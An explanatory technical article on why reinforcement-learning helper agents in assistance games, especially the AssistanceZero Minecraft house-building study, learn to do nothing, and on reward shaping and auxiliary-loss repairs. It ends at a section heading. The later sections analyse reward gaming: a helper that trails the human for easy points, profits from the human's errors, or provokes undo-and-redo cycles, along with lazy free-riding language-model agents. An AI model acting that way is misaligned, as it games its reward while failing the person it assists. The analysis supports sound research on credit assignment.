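# Reward shaping and auxiliary losses for helper agents that fail to act

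## The setting: a helper that shares a goal it cannot see

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Usually the designers know what they want and write it into the reward. A helper agent, an AI system that works alongside a person, has a harder job because it cannot see the person's goal. It has to infer the goal from what the person does and act on its guesses early enough to be useful.

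Helpers trained this way can end up doing nothing. Two common repairs are reward shaping, which adds to or alters the reward to make learning easier, and auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives used alongside the reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper on helping people build houses in the video game Minecraft, provides a well-documented case of the failure and of attempts at both repairs.

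### The assistance game

The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a human and a helper share one reward function but only the human knows the goal it depends on. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the situation as a decision problem with a hidden goal, in which the person is part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker, who might deliberately teach the helper. It also explains why the helper should share the person's reward rather than copy it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

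Formally, the game consists of:

- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the shared world at one moment;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the helper (the R is for "robot");
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, one of which, $\theta$, holds for the whole episode;
- a shared reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a goal into one number;
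- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The setting also includes a rule for how the world changes after each pair of actions, and a probability distribution from which the starting state and the goal are drawn. Both players know that distribution, but only the human sees the draw. At every step, both players act and get the same reward, and the world changes according to the rule.

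During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the helper's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The policy takes as input the states and actions so far, but not the reward. If the reward were included, the helper could often infer the goal directly from it.

Write $r_t$ for the shared reward at step $t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the value of a pair of policies $(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ is the discounted sum of these rewards that the pair earns on average:

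$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\right]$$

The formula has no separate term for learning about the goal, but the helper has an incentive to learn because a better idea of $\theta$ can earn it more reward. Two theoretical papers from July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), still define the game this way, giving both players the same reward and showing the goal only to the human.

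### Fixing the human

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Laidlaw and colleagues take the usual approach of fixing the human's policy and looking for the helper's best response to it, the $\pi_R$ that maximizes $J$. During training, they replace the live person with a human model, a program that imitates human behaviour.

With the human fixed, only one player is left making decisions. Treat the pair $(s, \theta)$ as the state of a new problem. The helper picks $a^R$, the human model draws its own action from known probabilities, and the world changes:

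$$P(s',\theta \mid s,\theta,a^R)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$$

Here $T$ is the rule for how the world changes, which now includes the human. The helper sees $s$ but not $\theta$, so the helper's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting on incomplete information. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*.

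The human's actions are what give the goal away. If the helper assigns probability $b(\theta)$ to each goal and then sees the human take action $a^H$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

In a small case like the running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human wants one of two shapes, and the next block goes either on top or at the side. Suppose the human model gives an 80% chance of a block on top when the human wants the first shape and a 20% chance when the human wants the second. If the helper starts with even odds, seeing one block placed on top raises its probability for the first shape to 80%.

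Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that optimising both players together also reduces to a single-agent POMDP, but the agent in this separate reduction is an imaginary coordinator that chooses a complete rule for what the human does under every possible goal. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. Exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, they can handle only very small games of this kind. If the human's policy is fixed, only the helper's own actions remain to be chosen.

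Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action in the remaining problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every action's outcome is certain, so no efficient general solution is known. Because the human model is fixed, it does not adapt to the helper, and any teaching behaviour must already be built into it. A helper fitted to an inaccurate model of people may also serve real people badly.

### Building a house with a blueprint only one player can see

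Laidlaw and colleagues wrote the Minecraft Building Assistance Game as a test environment for this problem. The simulator runs about a hundred times as fast as Minecraft and can connect to the real game when people play. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. The goal $\theta$ is a house, also represented as a grid of blocks, that the human can see but the helper cannot.

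The houses come from CraftAssist, an existing collection whose compilers asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit and used separate houses for training and testing. They estimate that there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier work on assistance games. A helper cannot store $10^{400}$ probabilities and update each one by Bayes' rule, so a neural network has to approximate this. But real houses have structure (walls continue, roofs are symmetrical), so the helper can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few human actions. Some jobs need very little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation that the human has already outlined, while the final decorations require knowing exactly what the person has in mind.

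At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block of a chosen type at a chosen location, or break a block. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. That total seems to include giving blocks to the other player, since placing and breaking alone come to about 12,000. Most actions are invalid at any given step, because players have limited reach and can't break empty space, and the program gives invalid actions zero probability. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes helping harder because fetching materials, an easy way to help, is unnecessary. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

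The helper's network receives the type of block at every location, the players' positions, the time, and a marker at each location showing who last placed or broke a block there. The marker lets the helper distinguish the human's work from its own.

The reward uses edit distance. Write $d(s,\theta)$ for the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world into the goal house. The reward for a step is the fall in that distance, with $s'$ for the world after both players have acted:

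$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct place or break action earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. Moving and waiting earn 0. (The paper's printed formula reverses the two terms, which would penalize correct blocks. The version here follows the paper's text.) Without discounting, the rewards over an episode sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a player gains nothing by placing a block and then breaking it.

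The reward is unclear for placing a block of the wrong type where the house should have a different one. By the definition of edit distance, the penalty should be 1, since someone now has to break the block before placing the right one. Laidlaw and colleagues give the reward as 0 in their appendix, but the instructions for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, list data folders with "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names, which suggests −1, at least for the recordings of human players. The difference affects how heavily a wrong guess is penalized.

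Because each place or break action changes the distance separately, the shared reward splits into a human part and a helper part:

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=R^H(s,a^H;\theta)+R^R(s,a^R;\theta)$$

Suppose the human places a correct block and the helper, in the same step, places an incorrect one. The parts are +1 and −1, and the shared reward is 0. The shared reward would also be 0 if the human's block were incorrect and the helper's correct. A training algorithm that receives only the sum cannot distinguish these two steps, although the simulator can calculate both parts exactly. The helper's actions also affect the human's later rewards, because $R^H$ depends on the state, which those actions help to produce. A helper that finishes a wall leaves the human fewer blocks to earn rewards with, and one that builds in the human's way may reduce the human's rewards by more than the helper's own part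 reflects.

### Who plays the human

For their experiments with PPO, the algorithm described below, Laidlaw and colleagues used a human model trained by imitation. They recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses, working alone in half of the episodes and with an experienced Minecraft player as helper in the other half. They then trained a network to predict the next action from the state and the goal.

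The imitation models predict individual moves well but are rather slow to build a whole house. After 20 minutes, real participants had completed 95% of their houses, while the best imitation model had completed about 71%, because small prediction errors build up over time. This gap is useful for testing because it leaves plenty for a helper to do, but it also means that the scores below describe help given to a weaker builder than the real participants.

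The formal definition has the human act on the current state and goal alone, but the imitation models with a memory of the episode predict people better than those without one. The problem still reduces to one player, because the human model's memory becomes another hidden part of the state, next to $\theta$.

### How PPO trains the helper

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO is model-free, so it does not predict what the world or the human will do next. It only makes actions more likely when they are followed by better-than-expected results. The settings below are those Laidlaw and colleagues list for their best PPO helper, which already includes repairs, so the baseline may have used some different settings.

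1. **Collect rollouts.** The current helper plays alongside the human model in 256 copies of the environment at once, for 64 steps in each. That gives 16,384 steps of experience per round of training, and there are 300 rounds, or about 4.9 million steps in all.

2. **Compute returns.** The return at step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from there onward, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A reward 14 steps away counts for about half, and one 100 steps away for well under 1%. In an episode of 1,500 steps this is short-sighted, but the return at any step still mixes together several dozen later actions by both players.

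3. **Subtract a baseline.** A second output of the network, the value function, predicts the return from the history so far, without seeing the goal. The return minus this prediction is the advantage, a measure of how much better things went than expected. In practice PPO combines predictions and observed rewards over different lengths of time (a technique called generalized advantage estimation, here also with a coefficient of 0.95), which reduces noise at the cost of trusting the value function more.

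4. **Adjust the policy.** PPO raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers it for actions with negative advantage. It "clips" each change: once an action has become 20% more or less likely than it was when the rollouts took place, there is nothing more to gain by pushing it further in that direction. The algorithm goes over each batch of experience three times and then collects a new one.

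5. **Keep some randomness.** An entropy bonus favours policies that spread their probability over many actions, so that the helper does not settle on a habit too soon. Its weight starts at 3 and falls to 0.01 over the first two million steps.

The baseline helper also had a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. In theory it should need this memory, because the evidence about the goal lies in the whole history of the human's actions.

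Put together, PPO minimises a sum of terms, and the sum is a good place to see how reward shaping and auxiliary losses differ:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c_V L_{\text{value}} - c_E\,\mathcal{H} + c_{\text{aux}} L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term uses the advantages, the second trains the value function, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy. Standard PPO has only these terms. Reward shaping changes the rewards $r_t$, which changes the returns and advantages and therefore the first two terms. The last term is an auxiliary loss, which acts on the network directly through its own gradient and does not change the returns.

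Suppose the designers want the helper to place more correct blocks. If they add half a point to the reward for each one, PPO will also credit the steps that led up to it, such as walking over to the wall, because the returns for those steps include the bonus. If they instead add a loss for choosing the right block type, the network gets a precise correction at the moment it places a block, but the walk gets no credit. The loss can be much less noisy because it does not depend on anything that happens afterwards. The bonus can teach a sequence of actions, but it also changes the objective the helper is trained to maximize, which can lead to behavior the designers did not intend.

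### Three measures and a helper that adds nothing

To test a trained helper, Laidlaw and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with the same human model on houses that had not appeared in training. They measured three things:

- **Overall goal %** is the average share of the house that stands complete at the end, whoever built it.
- **Human actions** is the number of place and break actions that the human model took. Walking does not count.
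- **Helper's goal %** is the share of the house that the helper built. Incorrect work evidently counts against it, since several of the helpers they tried scored below zero.

No single figure shows whether the helper is useful, because the overall share can rise when the human model happens to do more, and the number of human actions can fall when the helper gets in the way. A useful helper should leave the house at least as complete as before while the human does less. The helper's own share then shows whether the helper caused the difference.

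Building alone, the human model completed 70.8% of the house with 200 actions. With a baseline PPO helper trained on the shared reward, the pair completed 71.6%, and the human model took 203 actions. The margins of error are about one percentage point and three actions, so both differences could be noise. In both cases the human model needed about 2.8 actions for each percentage point of the house. The helper contributed 0.0%, with a margin of error of 0.8.

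PPO can build in this environment. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to build alone with the goal in view, it completed 96% of the house within five minutes. A helper can also make progress without seeing the blueprint, since AssistanceZero, their method of predicting the goal and planning ahead, built 27% of the house with the same human model.

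## Working out why the helper does nothing

A helper that contributes 0% may have learned to avoid building, or it may build but get things wrong as often as right. The two cases need different fixes, so it helps to know which one has occurred before changing the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues believe their baseline helper fails because the reward is too noisy for PPO to learn from. The reward depends on the human model's actions, which the helper influences only indirectly, and even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes be wrong and earn a penalty. Long episodes add more noise to every return. Early in training, the clearest pattern PPO can learn is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the helper ends up building little or nothing.

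Two observations fit this. First, PPO builds well when it works alone and can see the goal, so it can learn to move around and place blocks. Second, the helpers trained on the shared reward either waited and walked about or kept placing and breaking the same block. But Laidlaw and colleagues report no measurement of the noise, and several causes could produce this behaviour. The calculations below illustrate how each cause works. The discount factor of 0.95 comes from the experiment, but most of the other inputs are invented.

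### Most early attempts are wrong

Suppose a block that the helper places is correct with probability $p$. It earns +1 if correct and −1 if not, so on average it earns

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

Waiting gives a reward of 0, so placing a block is better on average only if $p$ is above 50%. At $p=0.1$, each attempt has an expected reward of −0.8. An untrained helper's $p$ is probably close to 0.1, because even at a location where the house needs a block, a random choice among the nine types other than air is right only 11% of the time.

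An untrained helper may also make many of these attempts. It has one way to wait and six ways to move, but with 20 empty spaces in reach and nine block types, it has 180 ways to place a block. If it chose evenly among these actions, it would place a block on 96% of its steps. The large entropy bonus at the start of training pushes it towards choosing this way. PPO therefore trains on a lot of bad building before it gets many examples of good building.

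The easiest way for the helper to improve on this is to build less. The network uses the same output weights at every location, so a small change to those weights can make placing a block less likely everywhere. To learn which block belongs where, the network has to make far more distinctions.

The 50% threshold drops if a block of the wrong type, in a place that needs some block, earns 0 rather than −1. If such mistakes happen with probability $q$, the average reward becomes $2p+q-1$. A helper that is certain a wall continues but does not know what the wall is made of would have $p+q=1$ and an average reward of $p$, so it could not lose reward by guessing.

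You can test for this cause by logging the share of placements that are correct during training, counting wrong types separately from wrong locations. This is easy to compute because the training program has access to the goal. If the share stays below the break-even point, the helper predicts the house so badly that it earns more reward by waiting. If the share is well above break-even and the helper still stops building, its inaction has another cause.

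### A correct block may add little to the shared return

When the helper places a correct block, it also takes away a reward that the human might have earned by placing the same block later. Suppose the human would have placed it $k$ steps later and now does nothing in that step instead. The shared return gains one point now and loses one discounted point later:

$$1-0.95^k$$

This comes to 0.05 at $k=1$, 0.40 at $k=10$ and 0.64 at $k=20$. The easiest blocks to predict are often those the human is about to place, which are worth the least.

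This also raises the break-even point. If nobody removes a wrong block, it costs a full point, while a correct one gains only $1-0.95^k$. Placing a block then pays only if

$$p>\frac{1}{2-0.95^k}$$

which is 71% at $k=10$ and 95% at $k=1$.

These figures are pessimistic because a human who finds a block already in place will usually do something else. If the human places a different correct block in that same step, the human's rewards are unchanged and the helper's block is worth the full point. The human model left about 29% of the house unfinished when it worked alone, so it rarely ran out of things to do. The true gain per block probably lay between the pessimistic figures and the full point.

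To measure the gain directly, you can save a state from the middle of an episode, make a copy with one correct block added, and run the human model forward many times from both versions. The difference in average return, including the point for the added block, is the benefit that PPO has to detect.

### The human's rewards add noise

Suppose the human earns +1 with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of every other step, and otherwise earns nothing. The variance of one step's reward is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. Discounting shrinks the variance of a reward $j$ steps ahead by a factor of $0.95^{2j}$, so over a long episode the human's part of the return has variance

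$$\frac{0.16}{1-0.95^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.0975}\approx1.64$$

and a standard deviation of 1.28. That is about three times the gain of 0.40 from a correct block at $k=10$. Averaging over repeated visits to the same situation reduces the noise, but it takes about 41 visits to bring the standard error down to 0.2, half the size of the gain.

By the same standard, about 10 visits are enough to detect the average loss of 0.8 from a bad guess. This is a quarter as many as the gain requires, because the loss is twice as large. This would explain why PPO learns to avoid building long before it learns that building well is rewarded.

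The assumed rate of 0.2 is a bit high. The human model took about 200 place and break actions in episodes of up to 1,500 steps, or roughly 0.13 per step, which would give a standard deviation nearer 1.1. Real building comes in bursts, though, and clustered rewards add more variance than independent ones. PPO also replaces some of the distant rewards with its value function's predictions, which would cut the 41 visits to about 22 if the value function were perfect and the settings matched the experiment's. But one round of training has only 16,384 steps, fewer than the number of possible actions, so the helper will hardly ever meet the exact same situation twice, and the network has to combine evidence from similar ones.

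It's tempting to think that the human's rewards teach the helper to be idle, since it gets paid while standing around. On average they don't. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the standard argument. PPO belongs to a family of methods that multiply each return by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. If part of the return, $b$, does not depend on that action, its average effect is

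$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\,b=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the equivalent proof for several agents. The human's unrelated rewards make each update less reliable, but they don't favour waiting over building. Noise on its own would leave the helper acting more or less at random. It becomes a cause of inaction when it hides the benefits of good building and leaves the larger penalties visible.

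Research on teams of learning agents gives some idea of how this noise grows. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) splits the variance of an agent's update into parts due to the state, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action, and shows that subtracting a baseline reduces only the part due to its own action. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the other agents' contributions as noise in each agent's update. With $N$ agents, the variance is approximately

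$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tested this in a simple game where each agent chooses one of several resources and all share the penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew 640-fold for 300 times as many agents, which is somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

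A helper and one human make only $N=2$, though. Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, and with two agents, two ordinary versions of PPO did about as well as the new method, which uses an engineering model of the system to give each agent a less noisy signal. With ten agents, the ordinary versions scored about −29 and the new method scored −9.7, where closer to zero is better. So having one partner does not by itself stop PPO from learning. In Minecraft, the noise from the human model probably matters because it adds to the difficulty of a hidden goal and a high rate of wrong guesses.

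*The Variance of Thought* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, distinguishes the problem of trying a good action from that of collecting enough experience to tell that it was good. It finds that the number of samples needed to tell can grow exponentially with the number of steps remaining. This result is for a model that gets a single reward at the end, so it doesn't apply to a helper that earns rewards along the way, but the distinction still does. A helper placing blocks at random will place correct ones fairly often, and its difficulty is learning that they were worth placing.

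The paper also argues against suppressing all the variance, because in a deterministic environment the variance comes entirely from the agent's own choices and shows which of them matter. That doesn't hold for a helper with a human partner, because some of the variance comes from the human's choices.

### One signal for two skills

PPO uses the same reward to train the helper to predict the house and to act on its predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that this is a large part of why the helper does nothing.

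Each placement tests a guess about one of 1,100 locations and yields a single number, to which the simulator adds the human's reward before passing it to PPO. A network trained directly to predict the goal can be given the correct answer for all 1,100 locations at every step. PPO can also get stuck in a way that direct training can't. Building raises the reward only once the predictions are good, but the policy improves its predictions mainly by building, so a helper that stops building has very little left to learn from.

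Some indirect evidence suggests that PPO failed to learn the prediction part. Removing the network's memory, which should be useful, raised the PPO helper's share from 0.0% to 2.2%. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory from AssistanceZero, which has a separate training signal for goal prediction, its share fell from 25.2% to −0.6%. That test had a margin of about five points, and AssistanceZero also plans ahead, so the training signal may not explain the whole difference. Still, it looks as though the memory was useful and PPO never learned to use it.

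However, poor prediction can't fully explain why the helper does nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried adding a goal-prediction loss to PPO, an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict the hidden house, but their best PPO helper did without it. A network can predict the goal fairly well without its policy using the prediction.

### The lazy agent problem

Inactive agents were a known problem in multi-agent learning well before the Minecraft experiment. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem in teams that learn from one joint reward. It attributes the problem to partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the environment.

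*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) describes lazy agents as ones that may be unable to tell whether they caused the team's reward. In one test, five agents fought a battle in the video game StarCraft, each learning independently from the shared reward. Only two learned to shoot, while the others roamed around. This was obvious from the number of shots per agent, but a team score could easily have hidden it.

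To fix this, Pina and colleagues gave an agent credit for a reward only if the agent had probably contributed to it. In a hunting game, for example, an agent got credit for a capture only if it could see prey just beforehand. They also trained a model to detect these contributions, and it agreed with their hand-written rules between 67% and 95% of the time, depending on the game. But those rules only roughly approximate causation, since an agent can see the prey and do nothing to help catch it.

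The same behaviour now occurs in groups of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures and calls it the direct equivalent of the lazy agent problem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents in which one plans and the other reasons. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or repeated the planner's message. To measure its influence, they blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence shrank during training, and the pair's score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

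In this case, Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss, which divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If a short conversation and a long one earned the same reward, each turn of the short one usually got a larger update. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the method reinforced them. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem. When an agent is inactive, it therefore makes sense to check the loss for this kind of bias before attributing the inactivity to the shared reward.

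The Minecraft helper differs from these agents because its partner, the human model, doesn't learn. In a team where everyone is learning, each agent has to keep adjusting to the rest, and one can become good at the task and leave the others with less and less to do. The human model never takes over the helper's share of the work in this way. The goal is also hidden from the helper. Methods that divide credit among teammates could remove some of the noise, but they would not reveal what the house looks like.

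### A checklist

These checks need only a simulator that records the two players' rewards separately and a training program that knows the goal.

1. Train the helper with the goal visible. Keep the human model, the shared reward and all other settings as they were. If the helper now builds well, the hidden goal is the main obstacle. If it still does nothing, look at the noise, the exploration settings or a possible bug. The visible-goal test by Laidlaw and colleagues changed several things at once: PPO worked alone, trained for 32 million steps instead of 4.9 million, and used a constant entropy weight of 0.03 instead of one that started at 3. It shows that PPO can learn to build, but it doesn't separate the effect of the hidden goal from that of a noisy partner.

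2. Log what the helper does. Count how often it waits, moves, places and breaks, how many of its placements are correct, and how often it breaks a block it has just placed. Frequent movement is not a bad sign, since more than half of a helper's actions are usually moves. Look at individual episodes too. The baseline helper's average of 0.0% had a margin of 0.8 points over 1,000 episodes, which implies that its contribution typically varied by a dozen points or so from one episode to the next. It must have done some lasting work, both good and bad. A different PPO helper scored 0.0% with a margin of 0.0, as one would expect if it left almost nothing behind. Another scored −14.4%, so it was building plenty and doing it badly. Encouraging more activity might help the idle one, but it could easily make the destructive one worse.

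3. Split the variance of the return by player. Write $G^H$ and $G^R$ for the discounted sums of the human's and the helper's own rewards. Then
$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=\operatorname{Var}(G^H)+\operatorname{Var}(G^R)+2\operatorname{Cov}(G^H,G^R)$$
Do this for many runs from the same saved state, because returns also differ between the start and the end of a house. If the human's term is much the largest, then removing or predicting the human's rewards should make learning easier. If the helper's term is the largest, most of the noise comes from its own guesses, and better goal prediction is more promising. A negative covariance means that the human tends to earn less when the helper earns more. The helper may be taking over work the human would have done, which is often fine, or it may be getting in the way.

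4. Track the entropy of the policy, together with the total probability of placing or breaking anything. If building becomes rare as the entropy bonus fades, the helper has probably learned to avoid it. If the entropy is still high at the end, the policy may never have learned much at all. A very early drop suggests that the helper settled on a habit before it had explored enough. The total entropy can be misleading on its own, because a helper that nearly always waits has low entropy even if it has no idea which block to place on the rare occasions when it builds. The bonus can also change how a helper fails. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on helpers that learned from their own actions' rewards, with the goal-prediction loss and a block-placing loss, which teaches the network which block type belongs where it has just placed one. Removing the entropy bonus took a helper with memory from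 −1.1% to an inert 0.0%, and one without memory from 2.8% to the −14.4% above.

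## Rewarding the helper only for its own actions

If the human's rewards drown out the effects of the helper's actions, the simplest repair is to leave the human's rewards out. The simulator already calculates both players' parts of the shared reward, so the change needs very little code:

1. Both players act as before, and the simulator works out how far the helper's own place or break action reduced the distance to the goal house.
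2. PPO receives only that number, $R^R(s,a^R;\theta)$. It never receives $R^H$, the human's part.
3. PPO computes returns and advantages and updates the policy in the usual way.

PPO now optimizes $G^R$, the helper's part of the return. The helper still sees everything the human builds, which it needs to infer the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues made this change to reduce the noise and to give the helper more incentive to act. It helped only slightly, and they acknowledge that PPO then no longer optimizes the assistance game's objective. AssistanceZero didn't need the change, since it learned from the shared reward throughout.

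### How much easier it makes learning

With the shared reward, the variance of the return has a human term, a helper term and a covariance term. The own-action reward leaves only the helper term. How much this helps depends on how often the helper acts.

In the earlier example, the human's part of the return had a variance of 1.64. Suppose the helper tries to place a block on 20% of its steps and gets half of those attempts right. Its reward at each step has a variance of 0.2, so its part of the return has a variance of $0.2/0.0975\approx2.05$. If the two parts are independent, dropping the human's part cuts the total variance by 44%, from 3.69 to 2.05. For an untrained helper that tries on 96% of its steps and gets 10% of those attempts right, the helper's part has a variance of about 3.8, so dropping the human's part removes only 30% of the total.

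The size of the signal may matter more than the noise. Suppose the human would have placed a block 10 steps later, but does nothing in that step if the helper places it now. Placing it now then raises the shared return by only 0.40, while it raises the own-action reward by the full point. PPO needs about 92 visits to the situation to bring the standard error down to half the gain with the shared reward, and about 8 with the own-action reward. Lower noise accounts for a factor of 1.8 in that reduction, and the larger gain for a factor of about 6.

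But part of the larger gain comes from crediting the helper for a block the house would soon have had anyway. If the human goes straight on to place a different correct block, the helper's block is worth the full point, and the number of visits falls only from 15 to 8. So in this example the own-action reward speeds up learning by roughly two to eleven times, with the largest speed-up for the blocks that help the human least.

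The own-action reward also doesn't address the problem of wrong guesses. An untrained helper still loses points on most of its attempts, so it still has an incentive to build less. This is probably one reason the change achieved so little on its own.

In some situations the own-action reward is actually the noisier of the two. From the formula for the variance of a sum, this happens when

$$\operatorname{Cov}(G^H,G^R)<-\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G^H)$$

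Two players competing for the same few blocks could produce such a covariance, because luck may decide who places each block while the total hardly changes. You can check for this with the same split of the variance that shows whether the human's rewards are the problem.

### A difference reward that stops after one step

Research on teams of learning agents has a closely related idea, the difference reward. It is the team's reward minus what that reward would have been if this agent had taken a default action. Take "do nothing" as the default and write it as $\varnothing$. For a single step in Minecraft, the helper's difference reward is

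$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)-R(s,a^H,\varnothing;\theta)$$

The human's part is the same in both terms and cancels. A helper that does nothing earns 0, so what remains is $R^R(s,a^R;\theta)$, the own-action reward. (There may be an exception when both players try to place the same block in the same step. The distance falls by one whether or not the helper acts, so its difference reward should be 0.)

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, and later Adrian Agogino and Tumer, used difference rewards to deal with a trade-off between two properties that an agent's reward should have:

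- **Alignment.** If an agent changes its action in a way that raises its own reward, the team's reward should go up too.
- **Learnability.** The agent's reward should depend much more on what the agent does than on what its teammates do.

The team's reward is hard to learn from because every agent affects it. A purely individual reward is easier to learn from but may conflict with the team's. The difference reward can avoid both problems. The term it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's actual action, so any change in that action that raises the difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of what the teammates contributed, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

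For one step, then, the own-action reward gets the best of both. The trouble starts when you add up one-step difference rewards over an episode. Each of them asks what would have happened in that step if the helper had done nothing, and ignores everything that follows. To include what follows, compare the helper's whole policy with a helper that never does anything. Write $J^H$ and $J^R$ for the human's and the helper's parts of the expected return. A helper that does nothing has $J^R=0$, so

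$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)-J(\pi_H,\varnothing)=J^R(\pi_R)+\left[J^H(\pi_R)-J^H(\varnothing)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the difference reward for the whole episode. Since $J(\pi_H,\varnothing)$ is constant, maximizing the difference reward is the same as maximizing the shared reward. The own-action reward keeps only the first term on the right and omits the bracket, which is the helper's effect on the reward the human earns. Omitting the bracket would be harmless if the helper had no such effect.

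The difference reward also depends on the choice of default. When a helper stands in a doorway and blocks the human, a default of doing nothing for one step would leave it standing there in the comparison too, so its difference reward for waiting is 0. If the comparison instead removes the helper from the world and runs the human model forward, the human can get through, so the helper's difference reward is negative.

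### What the helper no longer gets credit for

The missing bracket can be positive or negative. It is positive when the helper makes the human more productive, a benefit that the own-action reward leaves out. In Minecraft the effect of this omission may be fairly small, because both players have unlimited blocks and most ways of helping consist of building something. But the environment also has a version in which players collect blocks from a palette at one side of the world and can give them to each other. A helper could be very useful in that version by keeping the human supplied. It would receive no own-action reward for its deliveries, because the human would earn all the rewards for placing those blocks.

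The bracket is negative when the helper takes work that the human was about to do. A correct block placed $k$ steps early may then add only $1-0.95^k$ to the shared return, while the own-action reward always gives 1. This can reverse the ranking of two perfectly ordinary choices. Suppose that:

- the human is about to finish a row of bricks, and the helper is 95% sure that it knows the next one;
- on the far side of the house, the helper is 85% sure of a block that the human wouldn't reach for another 20 steps.

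The own-action reward averages 0.90 for the next brick and 0.70 for the far block, so the helper should take the brick. Under the shared reward, the far block is worth about 0.40 and the brick about 0, because placing the brick saves the human only one step and a failure loses a full point. A helper that learns from its own-action reward would tend to follow the human around and place the most obvious blocks, which could earn it a fairly high score while helping the human little.

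The own-action reward also treats the human's corrections differently from the shared return. Suppose the helper places a wrong block and the human breaks it two steps later, when the human would otherwise have earned nothing. The shared return loses 1 and gains 0.90, so the mistake lowers it by about 0.1. (If the human gives up a useful action to make the correction, the mistake lowers it by more, up to about a full point.) The own-action reward always subtracts 1, because the reward for the repair goes to the human. This matters because the helper can use a guess to find out what the human wants. Laidlaw and colleagues show their AssistanceZero helper building walls too high, seeing the human break one block, and then breaking the rest of the extra blocks. The helper's own-action reward includes credit for breaking the rest, but it penalizes the guess that led to the correction more than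 the shared return does, which pushes the helper back towards inaction.

The helper can also gain reward from the human's mistakes. If the human places a wrong block, the helper gets one point for breaking it and another for placing the right one. If the human had placed the right block first, the helper would have got no points for that block. The shared reward doesn't have this bias, because the human's −1 for the wrong block cancels the helper's point for breaking it, apart from discounting.

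The same problem can arise when the agents repeatedly undo and redo the same work. Without discounting, the shared reward for each cycle totals zero, but the helper's own reward can be positive. If the human model kept breaking a correct block and the helper kept replacing it, the helper would earn a point each time with no progress on the house. A perfect builder would never keep breaking correct blocks, but an imitation model that makes mistakes might, and a helper could learn to provoke those mistakes.

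### When it pays to shut the human out

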